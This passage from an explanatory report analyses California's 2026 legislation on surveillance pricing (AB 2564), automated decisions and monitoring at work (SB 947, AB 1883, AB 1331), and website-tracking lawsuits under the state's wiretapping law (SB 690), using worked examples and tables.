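Most of these had conditions. For a cart discount, for example, the retailer would have had to show that it was based only on the item in the cart, that everyone with the same item could get it on equal terms, and that no other personal information had affected it. Ward said that a retailer could still use someone's contact details to send the offer. For loyalty programmes and similar group offers, retailers would generally have had to publish the eligibility rules and available prices. Separate exceptions would have let retailers rely on credit reports when setting credit terms or refusing a transaction.

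Egg prices show how this would have worked. In an investigation that the bill's supporters cited, Consumer Reports and two other groups found that shoppers using Instacart at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., saw the same dozen eggs at five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Suppose a Californian grocer normally charges $4.59 for them.

| Price offered | Reason | Under AB 2564 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.79 | Software predicts from a shopper's browsing that she will not compare prices | Banned |
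| $4.79 | The grocer's app puts her in a random price test | Banned |
| $4.79 | Supplying her costs the grocer 20 cents more | Allowed |
| $3.99 | Every customer gets the offer this week | Allowed |
| $3.99 | Every loyalty-programme member gets the offer on published terms | Allowed |
| $3.99 | Software predicts from her location and purchases that she would otherwise go to a rival | Banned |

In the last case, the shopper would have lost a discount of 60 cents. The bill's opponents concentrated on cases like this one.

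### How the bill lost its penalties

*AB 2564 (Ward)*, a March 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill with large penalties. Certain public prosecutors could have sought $12,500 per violation. For intentional violations by a retailer, they could also have sought triple damages and the revenue the retailer earned from the violation. Consumers could have sued for a court order to stop the practice, but not for money.

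Senate amendments in June removed all of this. The day after the amendments, the bill left the Senate Judiciary Committee without the hearing it had been waiting for. The version the Senate passed did not include the penalties, though some later descriptions of AB 2564 still mention them.

Prosecutors could probably have enforced the ban against retailers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, since the final text preserved people's rights under other laws. CalPrivacy would not have had its usual role, because the new rules would have been outside the CCPA.

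### Did retailers really charge people more?

Supporters argued that companies now have enough data to estimate how much each shopper is willing to pay. The March analysis gives the example of a new parent buying nappies late at night in an unfamiliar shop. Software could infer that the parent is desperate and raise the price.

That example is hypothetical, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed four cases that journalists had reported:

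- A hotel room in Manhattan cost over $200 a night less when a reporter made his computer appear to be in Phoenix or Kansas City instead of the San Francisco Bay Area. In another instance the difference was more than $511.
- The Princeton Review, which prepares students for exams, charged different prices for tutoring by postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely to get a higher price.
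- The travel site Orbitz steered people with Mac computers towards more expensive hotels.
- Target's app showed a car seat at $72 more, and a vacuum cleaner at $148 more, when the shopper was inside a Target store.

AB 2564 would not have stopped most of these practices, because it did not cover services such as hotel rooms and tutoring. Only the Target case involved goods, and it is not a clear example of personal pricing, since everyone inside the store may have seen the same higher price.

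The Instacart investigation is better evidence about groceries. It used more than 400 shoppers in four US cities and found different prices for nearly three-quarters of the items tested, with some shoppers seeing prices up to 23% higher than others. Instacart later said it would end the practice. But the investigators described these differences as price experiments, which do not show that Instacart used personal profiles to set each shopper's price. A separate clause in AB 2564 on random variations would have covered such tests.

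The Federal Trade Commission studied the tools behind surveillance pricing and reported in January 2025 that at least 250 businesses had adopted technology capable of it. This figure does not measure how many had used the technology to charge individuals more.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that there was "no conclusive evidence" of companies using personal data to raise individual prices. It claimed that businesses mostly use the data for discounts, because a customer who sees a high price can quickly find a competitor. It also estimated that digital coupons save the average household $1,465 a year, but that figure covers digital coupons in general, many of which AB 2564 would have allowed. Supporters said that the price differences on Instacart could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, but a family would pay that much extra only if it kept getting the higher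 prices.

Economic theory does not settle the question either. If a shopper would pay up to $6 for eggs that cost $4.59, she gains $1.41 by buying them. A seller that knew her limit could charge $6 and take the whole gain. The committee's staff called surveillance pricing an example of this "perfect price discrimination", which overstates what retailers can do, because they can only estimate a shopper's limit. The staff also cited research suggesting that personalised prices can make companies compete harder and charge less, but only if they all have similar data and use it solely for pricing. If one company knows much more than its rivals, it can use targeted offers to keep its customers, and prices may rise.

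### The dispute over discounts

Chamber of Progress objected mainly that AB 2564 treated higher and lower personalized prices the same. It wanted a general exemption for genuine price reductions. It argued that retailers combine many pieces of information to decide who gets an offer, and that some would stop making offers if they had to publish every condition.

The August 21 amendments addressed some of its complaints, for example by adding discounts for first-time visitors and former members. But a retailer still could not have combined someone's purchases, location and browsing to choose a personal discount.

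Supporters had a good reason not to exempt every discount. A grocer could raise the listed price of eggs to $6 and then use each shopper's data to set a personal "discount", which would have the same effect as charging individual prices. The bill required a "bona fide market price" to prevent this, but a court might have found it hard to determine the genuine price if few customers ever paid it.

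A rule that exempted all discounts would therefore have been easy to avoid, while the rule in AB 2564 would have ended some offers that helped shoppers. Further amendments could have preserved more of these offers by allowing more kinds of discount, as the August amendments did, but each new exception made the bill more complicated for small retailers.

### How AB 2564 died

The Senate passed the surveillance pricing bill on August 31, the last day of the session. Because senators had amended it, the Assembly had to approve the new version by midnight, but it failed to do so, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

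Some early reports, including KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026), published on September 1, wrongly stated that the ban had passed. Both houses had voted for AB 2564, but not for the same text, so the Legislature had not passed it. Gizmodo credits KALW with later reporting the missed deadline.

Consumer Watchdog, which supported the bill, wrote that the Assembly "declined to take up" the final vote and cited heavy industry opposition. The late Senate vote also left Assembly members only hours to act. There is no roll call to show who would have voted against the bill, but it had received only 42 votes in May, with 17 members not voting, so losing two supporters could have defeated it.

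The two-year session is over, so another attempt will need a new bill. The California Retailers Association told Gizmodo it hoped the next one could "begin with the areas where there is genuine agreement".

Other places have gone further. Senate staff wrote in August that legislatures in four other states had passed bills on surveillance pricing. In September, Seattle's city council voted to ban the practice in grocery sales, according to Consumer Reports. That ban is similar in scope to the version of AB 446 that Ward refused to pursue in 2025.

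Retailers in California can still set customised prices, within limits. The state's civil rights law forbids them, among other things, to charge someone more because of race, and the CCPA's rules on notice and compatible use of data still apply to the businesses it covers. From January 2027, a shopper who suspects that a retailer is using purchased data to set her prices will be able to request deletion of that data under SB 923. She has no general right to the same price as everyone else.

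## What limits apply to automated decisions and to monitoring at work?

CalPrivacy's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) contain California's general rules on automated decisions. These rules cover only a few subjects, such as jobs, loans and housing, so they do not apply to a grocer that uses software to set a shopper's price. Three of the year's new laws add protections at work. SB 947 limits how employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. AB 1883 bans AI tools that read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

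### CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions

Technology that processes personal information is ADMT if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

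A bank employee who accepts every refusal that a credit model recommends does not meet this test, so the bank is using ADMT. If the employee studies each application and can reject the model's recommendation, the same model is not ADMT and the duties below do not apply.

Those duties also depend on the subject. They apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", which is one that gives or denies someone:

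- financial or lending services, such as a loan or a bank account;
- housing;
- education, including admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion;
- work, including hiring, promotion, pay, the assignment of tasks, demotion, suspension and dismissal;
- healthcare.

The regulations expressly exclude advertising.

Before using ADMT for a significant decision, a business must give the person a notice that explains the specific purpose, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how the business will use that output, and how to opt out. If the person opts out after the processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop.

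People can also ask how the technology reached a result about them. The business must explain the technology's logic well enough for them to understand how it processed their information. It must also tell them the outcome and what role the technology's output played in it. The business can withhold trade secrets.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out in these cases:

- It lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
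- It uses the technology only to assess how well an applicant would perform in a job or course, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.
- It uses the technology only to assign work or set pay, under the same two conditions.

These exceptions remove only the opt-out, so the business must still give people the notice and the explanation. Neither of the last two covers dismissal, so an employer that uses ADMT to decide whom to dismiss must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

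CalPrivacy completed the regulations in 2025, and the compliance deadline did not change in 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), published on November 20, and *The ADM moment* (Min), published on November 30, both give January 1, 2027 as the start date. A business that already uses ADMT for significant decisions must comply by that day, and one that starts later must comply from its first use.

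Employers that give the notice required by SB 947 do not have to give similar notices under other state laws, but businesses covered by the CCPA must still follow CalPrivacy's ADMT rules.

### Which employers and systems SB 947 covers

Many automated systems will fall outside CalPrivacy's rules because, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, the rules bind only businesses that the CCPA covers. By contrast, the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) applies to employers of any size, including state and local government, and to the contractors that supply them with labour. It protects employees but not independent contractors or job applicants.

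SB 947 defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. To qualify, the system must materially affect people, and its output must be used to assist or replace human discretion. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access tools, calculators, databases and other data compilations.

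The law therefore doesn't cover a log of when employees clocked in, but it probably covers software that turns the log into a reliability score. The law's definition is broader than CalPrivacy's definition of ADMT because it includes systems that only assist a human decision.

### When an employer may act on a system's output

From July 1, 2027, an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

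| Reliance on the system | Rule under SB 947 |
|---|---|
| Sole | Banned |
| Primary | Allowed if a person corroborates the decision and the employer gives written notice |
| Less than primary | No duty to corroborate or give notice |

SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". An employer that automatically dismisses everyone whose score falls below 40 clearly relies solely on the system. If a supervisor starts from a low score and then checks it against the employee's file, the employer probably relies primarily on the system. If a supervisor sees an employee drive a forklift dangerously and only later looks at the score, the employer is probably doing neither.

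When an employer relies primarily on the output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

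This check could be weaker than it sounds. Because a reviewer may rely on the same data as the software, an employer could argue that the reviewer only has to confirm that the software counted an employee's late arrivals correctly, without asking why the employee was late. The rule against incomplete or misleading output supports a more careful review, but SB 947 does not require the reviewer to understand the system or have authority to change the decision, both of which CalPrivacy's test for human involvement requires.

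### Notice, access to data and banned inferences

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must be a separate document in plain language, and it must state that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system;
- a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- the employee can contact a named human for more information, including about their right to a description of their data;
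- the employer may not retaliate against them for using their rights.

The law asks for "contact information for a human", so a general chatbot would not be enough.

The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. SB 947 sets no deadline for the answer, and the employer must remove details that would identify customers or colleagues. A description is less useful than the data itself because the employee cannot check each entry. If the CCPA covers the employer, the employee can also request the information itself under that law's right to know.

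Some bans apply to every use of an automated decision system, not only to discipline. An employer may not use one to break labour, safety, employment or civil rights laws, or to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, disability or sexual orientation. It also may not use one to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". For example, an employer could not use software to predict who will join a union and then cut their hours.

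The final text of SB 947 contains no separate ban on behavioural analyses, although WilmerHale describes the bill as banning them. Employers may therefore still analyse how employees behave if they respect the other limits.

### Enforcement and exemptions

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. An employer owes a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In a civil action, a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees and order the employer to stop the violations.

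The law does not itself give employees a right to sue. They may be able to sue under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for many Labor Code violations. SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331 are all in that code, and none expressly excludes such suits.

SB 947 makes cases easier to bring by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The word "deactivation" appears to be left over from an earlier draft, since the final text refers to "disciplinary or termination" decisions everywhere else. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift for a dismissal. That argument is weak when the dismissal is a punishment, because punishment is a form of discipline,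 but stronger when software chooses whom to lay off to save money.

A union contract can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects employees from "algorithmic management", which the law does not define. The law also exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs in order to comply with federal laws or contracts on aircraft development, defence, national security or space.

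### What changed after the veto of SB 7

Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt, SB 7, on October 13, 2025. The bill would have required employers to give workers written notice before using automated systems for a wide range of employment decisions, to keep a list of the systems in use, and to tell job applicants when using one in hiring.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that the governor criticised SB 7's "unfocused notification" requirements in his veto letter. The bill would have required employers to give notice even for a scheduling tool that had not been used against anyone.

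Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 on February 2, 2026 to address the governor's concerns. The bill drops the advance notice and does not cover hiring. Employers have to notify employees only after relying primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss them. This is when employees most need the information, but they may not know about a system until they have already lost their job because of it. CalPrivacy does require advance notice, but only from businesses that the CCPA covers and only for ADMT.

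Lawmakers narrowed SB 947 further as it moved through the Legislature, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier versions in 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | "Workers", including those whom a company deactivates | Employees |
| Data on request | A copy of the worker's data from the last 12 months | A description of the employee's data |
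| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed, for damages | Removed |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Start | No separate date | July 1, 2027 |

Deactivation means blocking someone from the app through which they get work. Its removal matters most to ride-hailing and delivery drivers, whom California law generally treats as independent contractors. They may have more protection under CalPrivacy's regulations, which cover contract work as well as employment. A driver deactivated by an algorithm could ask a covered company for an explanation.

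### An example: scheduling software flags a warehouse worker

Suppose Luis works at a large warehouse whose owner is covered by the CCPA. Software assigns shifts, records absences and gives each employee a reliability score. When Luis's score falls below a set level, the software recommends dismissing him.

Assigning shifts is a significant decision, so if the software does this without human involvement, the employer must give Luis a notice under CalPrivacy's regulations. The employer can probably refuse to let him opt out of the automated scheduling if the software works as intended and does not discriminate. The dismissal has to be assessed separately.

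| Stage | CalPrivacy's regulations, if the software is ADMT | SB 947, if the employer relies primarily on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the software | Explain how it will use the software and how Luis can opt out or appeal | No duty |
| Before dismissing Luis | Respect an opt-out, unless it offers a human appeal | Have a person corroborate the decision |
| When telling Luis | No separate notice | Give the stand-alone written notice |
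| If Luis asks afterwards | Explain the logic and outcome, and hear any appeal it offered | Describe the data about him that the software used |

If this happens in March 2027, only the regulations apply. The employer can let the software make the decision alone, as long as it gave Luis the notice and offers him an opt-out or an appeal. From July 1, SB 947 forbids the employer from relying on the software alone. A later appeal will not satisfy SB 947, because a person must corroborate the decision when the employer makes it.

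Suppose that in August a supervisor checks Luis's file and finds that three of his absences were approved sick leave. The score is misleading, so the employer cannot legally use it to dismiss him. If the software counts lawful sick leave against everyone, the employer may also be breaking the ban on using a system to violate labour law.

If the supervisor instead finds that Luis missed all the shifts without an excuse, the employer can dismiss him and give him SB 947's notice. If the supervisor understood the score, considered the other evidence and had authority to keep him, the software was not ADMT for this decision, and Luis would have no right under the regulations to an explanation of its logic. Careful review therefore frees the employer from some duties, but those duties can apply again if even one supervisor approves recommendations without reading them. It is safer for a large employer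 to give CalPrivacy's notice anyway.

If the employer also measures Luis against a quota for packing boxes, it may have to follow California's existing rules for large warehouses, which require a written description of each quota. SB 947's notice does not replace that duty.

A family firm with 30 employees and revenue below the CCPA's threshold would usually have to follow SB 947 but not CalPrivacy's regulations.

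### Tools that read emotions or collect neural data

AB 1883 restricts how employers monitor people, regardless of how they use the results. Private and public employers may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026).

A workplace surveillance tool is any system or device that collects information about employees' activities, communications, bodies or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation. These tools include cameras, microphones, location trackers and time-tracking software. Neural data must come from measuring the nervous system, so guesses about the brain based on other data, such as typing speed, do not count.

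The examples below show how the ban would probably apply.

| Tool | Under AB 1883 |
|---|---|
| Call-centre AI that scores an employee's voice for frustration | Banned |
| AI that reads staff messages to identify unhappy employees | Banned |
| An AI headset that measures an employee's brain activity to track concentration | Banned |
| AI that analyses only customers' emotions on calls | Allowed |
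| AI cameras that count the boxes an employee packs | Allowed |
| Interview software that scores a job applicant's enthusiasm | Allowed, because the applicant is not an employee |

The last example is a significant gap, because an employer may use a tool on applicants that it would have to turn off once it hired them. The employer could still have to give applicants notice under CalPrivacy's regulations if the software makes the hiring decision.

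AB 1883 does not define "emotional state". Anger and sadness clearly qualify, but tiredness and concentration are harder to classify. A camera that warns a truck driver who is falling asleep probably detects a physical condition.

AB 1883 also has a safety clause, but its wording is unclear. It lets an employer use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that a safety purpose makes any tool lawful, even one that detects anger, or that safety tools are lawful only if they do not read emotions or collect neural data. The first reading fits the words better, because the second makes the reference to safety redundant. But the first would let an employer defend almost any emotion-reading tool by arguing that calm employees have fewer accidents. A court might avoid that result by requiring evidence that the tool is for safety. The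 European Union's AI Act, which also restricts emotion recognition at work, states its exception for medical and safety reasons more clearly.

AB 1883 has the same exemption as SB 947 for certain federal aircraft, defence and space work.

An employer may owe up to $500 for each violation. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each employee counts as one violation, a company that used emotion-reading software on 400 call-centre staff could owe up to $200,000.

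Earlier versions of AB 1883 went much further. GovBuddy's summary, which still follows one of them, describes limits on facial recognition, on analysing the way people walk, and on inferring religion or disability. Those limits are not in the bill as signed, although SB 947 will ban employers from using an automated decision system to infer protected status. The Senate Appropriations Committee also removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. One penalty clause still mentions recovery by "an employee", which could lead someone to test whether that right is entirely gone.

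### Surveillance in workplace bathrooms

California already banned employers from making audio or video recordings of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order, as the California Legislature's *AB 1331* analysis explains. AB 1331 also covers devices that can track someone in a bathroom without recording sound or pictures, such as phones and badges. Like AB 1883, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

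The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) bans employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms with surveillance tools unless a court orders it. Employees can leave these tools outside, except employees who must legally stay available during a meal or rest break. The law does not count smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors or body scanners that automatically detect weapons as surveillance tools.

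An employer does not break the rule if an employee chooses to take a device inside. It can also require employees to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification, for safety, or for opening a locked bathroom. The badge or alarm must not detect or record audio or video, or have AI built into it. A simple door badge would meet these conditions.

Employers may also check surveillance tools for a person's "one-time entry and exit". This probably lets an employer see when someone entered and left, and so how long they stayed. A warehouse could then record a 12-minute visit as time off task. Other labour laws may limit any punishment, but AB 1331 does not forbid calculating the length of the visit.

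The 2025 version would have done more to prevent this, because it banned collecting data on how often workers used the protected areas. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* analysis, those areas also included locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. The law that passed covers only bathrooms, so an employer can use a location tracker in a breakroom. The older ban on recording still applies in locker rooms and changing rooms.

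The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The law has the same federal exemption as AB 1883 and allows surveillance that other state or federal rules require.

Governor Newsom issued a signing message with each of the two surveillance bills. In the general announcement, he described the bathroom rule as protecting employees' privacy and the workplace laws together as a way of "putting people at the center".

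### The unions' case for the laws

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the two surveillance bills and co-sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, argued that the three bills would "ensure human control over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first" (California Federation of Labor Unions (2026)).

Legislative staff gave more specific reasons for human oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), accepted that automated systems can find patterns in huge datasets and work far faster than people, but called them hazardous for life-changing decisions without proper oversight. As Luis's score shows, software can count absences accurately and still miss the fact that excuses them.

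The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *AB 1883* (2026) argues that people should not have to give up their privacy for a job. This is a good answer to the claim that employees consent to monitoring, because someone who needs the wage can rarely refuse a headset or a camera.

The recording ban, the warehouse quota law and the CCPA already applied before California passed its 2026 bills, and CalPrivacy had finished its ADMT regulations. Annette Bernhardt, who directs a programme on technology and work at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, therefore overstated the gap when she told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. But none of the existing rules stopped an employer from letting software alone choose whom to dismiss.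 *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other US state bans this.

Supporters also overstated what the laws achieved. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity told Merchant that the year's worker bills ensured people could not be "surveilled without limits". Outside bathrooms, AB 1883 and AB 1331 restrict only emotion-reading tools and the collection of neural data. An employer can still record keystrokes, track a delivery van all day and score every worker on speed.

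### Are the definitions too vague?

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition to SB 947. It argued that the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would cause compliance problems, WilmerHale reported. It also objected to the costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The first half of CalChamber's objection is the weaker one. The definition of an automated decision system is broad, but California adopted the same wording in 2023 for its inventory of high-risk systems in state government. The wording leaves some doubt about ordinary office software. A spreadsheet that ranks sales staff could count as "data analytics" that issues a score, and SB 947's exclusions mention calculators and databases but not spreadsheets. Even so, the employer must corroborate or give notice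 only if it relies on the spreadsheet primarily to discipline or dismiss someone.

CalChamber's objection to undefined standards is stronger. SB 947 depends on the difference between sole, primary and lesser reliance but defines none of these terms. It also does not define discipline. A suspension counts, but an employer cannot be sure whether a verbal warning does, or giving worse shifts to people with low scores. CalPrivacy's three-part test for human involvement shows that lawmakers could have been more precise. SB 947 does not direct any agency to write detailed rules, so the Labor Commissioner and the courts will have to settle these questions case by case.

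Tobey and colleagues called the ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights "broadly worded", and it extends beyond employment rights, perhaps to voting or suing a landlord. But an employer violates it only by taking adverse action against a worker for using those rights, which an employer acting in good faith has little reason to do.

An employer can avoid most of the uncertainty by treating every score that contributes to a dismissal as the primary reason. The employer would then have a person check the decision properly, record what they looked at and give the employee the notice. This takes some time, but careful employers already do much the same before dismissing someone. The burden is heavier for a company that issues thousands of automated warnings a week, if warnings count as discipline.

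The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) made broader complaints, including that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications". That description is hard to accept because the law's main duties concern discipline and dismissal. Contrary to the article's other claims, the final text of AB 1883 does not severely restrain productivity monitoring or let employees sue. A farm can still use AI to count the crates each picker fills, provided that the software does not also assess the picker's mood.

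## What changes for website tracking and privacy settings?

Two of the year's laws deal with tracking on websites and apps, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 690 removes people's right to sue over one kind of online tracking under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), the state's wiretapping law. AB 2561 stops apps and operating systems from undoing a privacy setting that a user has chosen.

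### How a 1967 wiretapping law came to apply to websites

The Legislature passed CIPA in 1967 to stop people from tapping phones and secretly recording conversations. Violations are crimes, and anyone injured by a violation can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. They do not have to prove any loss to sue.

Lawyers use three sections of the Penal Code against websites:

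| Section | What it covers | Private suits from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 631 (wiretapping) | Reading the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent | Yes |
| 632 (recording) | Eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent | Yes |
| 638.51 (pen registers) | Using a pen register or trap-and-trace device without a court order | Not against private companies over websites or apps |

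A pen register is a device or process that records the "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" of outgoing communications, but not their contents. A traditional one lists the numbers a phone calls. A trap-and-trace device records the same kind of information for incoming communications, such as a caller's number. California added this section in 2015, mainly to set rules for police seeking court orders to use such devices.

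Plaintiffs apply these terms to cookies and pixels. A cookie is a small text file that a site stores in the visitor's browser, and a pixel is an invisible image that makes the browser contact another company's server. When someone opens a page, these tools can send the visitor's IP address to an advertising firm. Plaintiffs argue that opening the page is an outgoing communication, that the IP address is "addressing information", and that the tracking software is a "process" that records it.

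In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal court in San Diego accepted the main step in this argument. Kochava, a data broker, had supplied code that collected location data from users of other companies' apps, and the judge held that a "process" could include such software. Most federal judges in California have followed that reasoning, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), for example, a judge let visitors to gamespot.com sue over trackers that sent their IP addresses to other companies. The visitors had disclosed their addresses to the site, but that did not mean they had agreed to disclose them to the companies behind the trackers.

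State trial judges have mostly disagreed. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical*, the judge wrote that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". No California appeals court has published a decision on the question. The committee's staff found both positions reasonable but preferred the federal one, because courts had already applied the similar federal law to internet communications before 2015.

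### How many businesses faced lawsuits

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored SB 690 and was campaigning for it, told the committee that the number of lawsuits had risen from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later, and that tens of thousands more businesses had received letters demanding money. Sources disagree about how many of the suits SB 690 affects. PPC Land (2026) treats the increase as a rise in the kind of case that the bill ends, and the committee's staff also thought that pen-register claims made up most of the increase. But Sourcepoint's *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026) describes wiretap claims, which SB 690 does not affect, as the larger source of cases.

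Many businesses settle because of the fixed damages. At one violation per visitor, a site with 1,000 Californian visitors could owe $5 million. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a small family solar installation company that learned in May it faced a claim for more than $35,000. According to the alliance, one solo lawyer targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, who had never been a customer of any of the companies.

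### What SB 690 changes

From January 1, 2027, only the Attorney General may sue a "private actor" for a pen-register or trap-and-trace violation on a website, online application or mobile application. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) does not change what counts as a violation, so WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that the tracking is now legal.

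The Attorney General can seek the same damages that private plaintiffs could, but may never do so. The alliance told legislators that the office had never enforced CIPA over online activity. If the office did sue, it would have to deal with the split between federal and state judges, which SB 690 leaves unresolved, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

The wording may also protect fewer defendants than the sponsor wanted. The alliance listed Los Angeles's transit authority among the businesses and organisations facing suits, but SB 690 does not stop private suits over the authority's website because a public agency is not a "private actor". The bill's protection may not extend to marketing emails either. They can contain pixels that report when someone opens the message, and a plaintiff could argue that an email is neither a website nor an app.

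### Which pending lawsuits end

SB 690 also ends pending pen-register claims if the lawsuit began no more than two years before the law's "operative date". Sourcepoint notes that the bill never defines that term. But Shumaker's *California SB 690* explains that the bill has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on the state's default date of January 1, 2027. The two-year period therefore starts on January 1, 2025.

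The table shows what happens to a pen-register claim by a private person against a company's website.

| When the person sued | Result |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2024, and the case is still pending | The claim can continue |
| March 3, 2025, and the case is still pending on January 1, 2027 | The claim ends |
| March 3, 2025, with a final judgment in June 2026 | The judgment stands |
| November 16, 2026, and the case is still pending on January 1, 2027 | The claim ends |
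| January 11, 2027, over a visit in 2026 | Only the Attorney General could bring the claim |

SB 690's two-year window can lead to different outcomes for almost identical cases. The bill would not end *Mirmalek v. Los Angeles Times*, in which the newspaper faced billions of dollars in potential damages, because that case was already in court in 2024. A similar 2025 case against iHeartMedia falls within the window, so the bill could end it.

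Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, wrote the day after the signing that the affected claims were no longer viable. People can still sue on those claims until the end of 2026, but a new suit would have little value unless it finished before January. Only the pen-register claim ends, so a lawsuit that also alleges wiretapping can continue on the wiretapping claim.

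Plaintiffs may challenge the retroactive rule as unconstitutional. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw this and added a clause that keeps the rest of SB 690 in force if a court strikes that rule down. No court appears to have ruled on the question yet. An earlier case, *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's* (2006), favours the defendants. In that case, the California Supreme Court applied new limits on who could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law to cases already pending.

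### How lawmakers narrowed the bill

Senator Anna Caballero's first version of SB 690, from early 2025, was much broader. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Lawmakers Narrow SB 690*, it would have exempted companies acting for a "commercial business purpose" from liability under all three sections in the table above and under a separate rule on mobile phone calls. That term covered any processing of personal information that furthered a business purpose under the CCPA or was subject to the CCPA's right to opt out. The Senate passed this version 35–0.

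The exemption also applied outside websites. Committee staff warned that the exemption could protect a company that secretly recorded private conversations for a commercial reason. Opponents added that companies could spy on people to train AI. The text supported their concern, because the CCPA's business purposes include internal research for technological development.

For the committee's hearing on July 1, 2026, Caballero agreed to replace the exemption with the current rule on who may sue. No member of either house voted against the new version on August 28. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes the abandoned exemption, though the final text is below it.

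### Claims for wiretapping and recording

Wiretap claims are harder to win than pen-register claims because they require proof that someone read, or tried to read, the contents of a communication while it was in transit. Courts generally do not count contact details or location as contents, but they do count search terms, as well as web addresses that reveal what someone is reading about. In a 2022 case about hospital websites, a judge treated addresses containing words such as "colitis" as contents, so patients could sue Meta for intercepting them through its pixel.

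Judges have struggled with CIPA's rule about communications in transit. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for a clinic because the evidence showed that Meta had not read a patient's communications before they arrived. He called the law's language "a total mess" and urged the Legislature to start again.

Recording claims face a different obstacle because courts usually presume that online messages are not confidential, since a written message already leaves a record that the recipient can share. A company's own promises can overcome this presumption. The period-tracking app Flo told users that it would keep their health information private but passed some of it to Meta. A jury found that Meta had unlawfully eavesdropped on or recorded users' confidential communications.

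According to Pan and colleagues, plaintiffs are already turning to these claims, and to federal wiretap law and California's computer-access law. Others allege fraud when a site keeps setting cookies after a visitor rejects them in its banner. A company that installed a cookie banner to avoid a CIPA suit can therefore face a different suit if the banner does not work.

### AI chat and call tools

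SB 690 does little to help companies whose AI tools handle conversations, because the tools process the contents of those conversations. Frankfurt Kurnit lists chat tools among the common targets of the remaining wiretapping and recording claims.

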